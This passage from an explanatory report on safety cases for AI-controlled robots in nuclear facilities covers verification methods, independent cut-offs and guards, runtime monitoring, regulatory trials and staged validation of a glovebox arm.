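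The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team adjusted both models to match the same 100 handovers. The formal result is essentially the product of four success rates: 0.929 for sensing the pull, 0.969 for tracking the object, 0.98 for holding it and 0.998 for avoiding the crash. Three of the four came from the physical experiments.

The experiments were also enough to show that the robot meets the research target but misses the factory one. It succeeded in 88 of 100 runs, which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 80% to 94%. Webster and colleagues accept that the experiments alone would have given a similar success rate, but argue that agreement between the methods adds confidence. The disagreements seem more valuable, because they exposed two wrong models and a possible crash in the robot's software.

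Some of the other requirements show how one method can cover what another leaves out:

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulated runs that passed | Physical runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not release the object if the person is not ready | Always holds | 53 of 53 | Situation never arose |
| Start at a restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Situation never arose | 90 of 90 |

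The formal model contained no speeds or distances, so it could not address the last two requirements. Simulation and experiments both showed that the robot sometimes moved too fast as it reset itself. Only the experiments tested its speed close to a person, because the simulated person never came within 10 cm.

### When all the evidence shares one mistake

Tests, simulations and proofs can agree because they rest on the same wrong assumption. Adding more methods makes a safety case look more convincing, even if none of them could have revealed the mistake.

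The first requirement in the table comes close to this. The formal model assumed that people always did the right thing and that the sensors never wrongly reported a person as ready, so the proof could hardly have failed. The simulation used the sensor readings to determine whether the person was ready, so it could not detect wrong readings. In the experiments, every volunteer was ready every time. Two of the three methods gave a perfect result, but none tested whether a sensor error could make the robot let go too early.

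Webster and colleagues warn against running tests and proofs on the same formal model, because both would inherit its errors. They point to an earlier project on robot navigation in which engineers built the simulator and the formal model independently. An error in one is then less likely to appear in the other, and when their results disagree, the engineers know to look for an error.

This answers only part of the objection, because two teams can misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way or copy the same outdated drawing of a glovebox. Physical tests in the real glovebox would catch the outdated drawing but not a situation that nobody thought to test, as the volunteers' good behaviour shows. A safety case can help by listing the assumptions behind each claim, so reviewers notice when several claims depend on the same one. Engineers can also add a safeguard that works even if that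 assumption is false.

### Assuming that the AI component fails

In their 2023 trial, ONR and the Environment Agency advised analysts to set the probability of an AI failure to 1 if the failure could have serious consequences. The safety case then has to show that the rest of the system prevents harm.

Suppose a glovebox arm has a separate cut-off that fails once in 1,000 times when it is needed. If the AI gives a dangerous command in one job out of 1,000, and the two failures are independent, both happen in one job out of a million. If the analysts instead assume that the AI gives a dangerous command in every job, they can claim only a failure rate of one in 1,000 jobs, but they no longer need roughly 3,000 runs without a dangerous command to support their figure for the AI. They can recover the stronger claim by adding another independent barrier, such as a containment that withstands the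 arm's hardest blow.

The assumed failures must include the AI giving its worst possible command. An AI component that stops responding is fairly easy to detect, but one that sends a believable command in the wrong direction is hard to detect. The cut-off also has to be independent of the AI, because if both rely on the same camera, a scratch on its window could disable both.

The trial's participants suggested further safeguards. Conventional software could check the arm's movements one at a time. After a fault, the system could put itself into a safe state, giving the operator time to decide what to do. Separate monitors could look for unexpected effects, such as more dust or waste than usual. The participants also recommended locking the AI's algorithms so they do not change during use.

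### A pond robot with whiskers

In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) compare a simple guard with a more capable safety system. Their example is a hypothetical robot that surveys a spent-fuel storage pond more than 10 m deep at a nuclear site. The robot uses machine learning to interpret camera images and could hit the pond's structure or contents. They estimate that a collision would cause a radiation dose of less than 2 mSv.

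The guard consists of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. Engineers can test each part and estimate how often the guard will fail, without analysing the AI.

The whiskers have to be long enough to allow for how far the robot drifts after it loses power. If it is moving at 0.5 m/s and the water slows it by 0.25 m/s every second, it drifts another 0.5 m. At 1 m/s, it drifts 2 m. Simulation could give a first estimate of this distance, but a physical test would have to confirm it.

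The alternative is a rule-based system that steers the robot away from obstacles. It adds an independent sensor, such as a laser scanner, to the camera. If either detects an obstacle, a separate controller uses written rules to choose a response. Engineers can check the rules with model checking. Some tools do this by running the program itself, which reduces the risk that the model differs from the code. Anderson and Dennis knew of no such tool that could also check timing, so they propose a timer that stops the robot completely if it does not react soon enough.

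| | Whisker guard | Rule-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an obstacle | Cuts the power on contact | Steers or backs away before contact |
| What the operator can claim | Contact cuts the power, with a failure rate based on a few simple parts | The rules choose a permitted response, and the second sensor detects obstacles at a stated rate |
| Claim needed for the AI | It rarely triggers the guard | None for collision safety |
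| Main costs | Interrupted work and wear on the guard | An extra sensor, safety-grade software and formal verification |
| Readiness in 2023 | Usable | Needed better tools |

The guard still depends a little on good navigation. If the robot bumps into things often, the switches will wear out, or the operators may disable the guard to get their work done. For a collision with such limited consequences, the whiskers seem the better choice. The rule-based system becomes worthwhile if stopping is dangerous, or if the robot would stop too often to be useful.

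### Separate safety systems in recent projects

Engineers are now trying to combine these approaches. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 projects, including a small wheeled robot that photographs radioactive areas of a nuclear site. Its design includes an intelligent safety system that works alongside the main controls but is physically separate from them. The engineers examine it with model checking, simulation and runtime verification, in which a monitor checks the requirements while the robot works. According to the review, how to show that such a robot is acceptable for nuclear use is an open problem.

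Another project in the review concerns a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. Physical tests also revealed hardware limits that affected requirements the arm had seemed to meet in simulation.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a second trial by British regulators, in which participants built mock safety cases for AI that inspects X-ray images of welds and AI that identifies nuclear waste. Neither system controls a glovebox arm. The cases were organised around three claims: the requirements are clear enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems could not fit existing regulation, though ONR says this is not a formal regulatory position.

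The weld system's target is to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. It could meet this target by detecting all of 29 suitable test defects, but ONR notes that real defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high. Engineers may have to use artificial defects, and would then need evidence that these resemble real ones.

One of the waste systems recognises about 80% of the items it is meant to find. The people who do the job now send no items to the wrong kind of storage, and the operator wants to keep it that way. A separate gamma detector, which does not use AI, checks the items the AI has identified. This should catch items the AI identifies wrongly, but items it misses would need another check. Designers have to make sure that a safeguard covers each dangerous kind of failure.

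ONR also cites an April 2026 research report that it commissioned. The report found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that many nuclear sites could use AI successfully in combination with other technology. The earlier advice to assume that the AI fails therefore still looks sound for a robot that could breach a containment.

### Keeping the case up to date

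A safety case can become false after the robot enters service. ONR warns that gradual changes in the data an AI receives can invalidate earlier evidence, as can planned upgrades. It recommends monitoring the system in use and deciding how much of the evidence each kind of change affects, because not every change requires a complete new set of tests.

For the glovebox arm, new gripper pads might require new tests of grip strength but leave the measurements of the frame's position valid. A new camera would affect every claim that depends on vision. If monitoring shows that the arm now drifts 8 mm from its path instead of 6 mm, the planned clearance of 16 mm is no longer enough. The operator can increase the clearance to 18 mm, repair the arm or stop using it. The York method covers only the work before a robot enters service, so the operator needs separate arrangements for handling these changes.

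### From inert pellets to unattended work

An operator can also gather evidence in stages, starting where a failure would do little harm. ONR suggests starting with strict controls if the AI's reliability is very uncertain. The operator can later relax any that experience shows to be unnecessary. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also call for staged physical validation. They note that controlled experiments can show a task is feasible but typically leave out rare hazards and long periods of unattended work.

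For the glovebox arm, the stages might be:

1. Inert pellets in a mock-up. Engineers inject faults and check that the planner, sensors and cut-off work together. At 20 pellets a day, the 299 clean runs needed to support a 99% success rate would take 15 days.
2. Inert pellets in the actual glovebox, before any radioactive material goes in. This tests the real lighting, layout and calibration. ONR and the Environment Agency warned in 2023 that tests at a factory may not be enough, because small changes in surroundings can affect an AI system.
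3. Radioactive pellets, with an operator who approves each movement before the arm makes it.
4. Radioactive pellets, with an operator who watches remotely and can stop the arm.
5. Unattended work for limited periods, with the cut-off and the strengthened containment still in place.

If the robot will work without an operator in the next stage, the operator's interventions in this stage have to count as failures. For example, if a robot arm completes 300 jobs but the operator rejects a dangerous movement in 12 of them, only 288 jobs (96%) count as successes for unattended work.

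Each stage also leaves something untested. Tests with inert pellets cannot show whether radiation will damage a joint sensor, and a week of supervised work may be too short for such damage to appear. The team should decide in advance which events, such as contact with the frame or a major software update, would send the arm back to an earlier stage.

ONR advises operators to consider from the start whether their facilities can accommodate later changes to the controls. A team that hopes to run the arm unattended should therefore install the cut-off and monitoring sensors before any radioactive pellets arrive.
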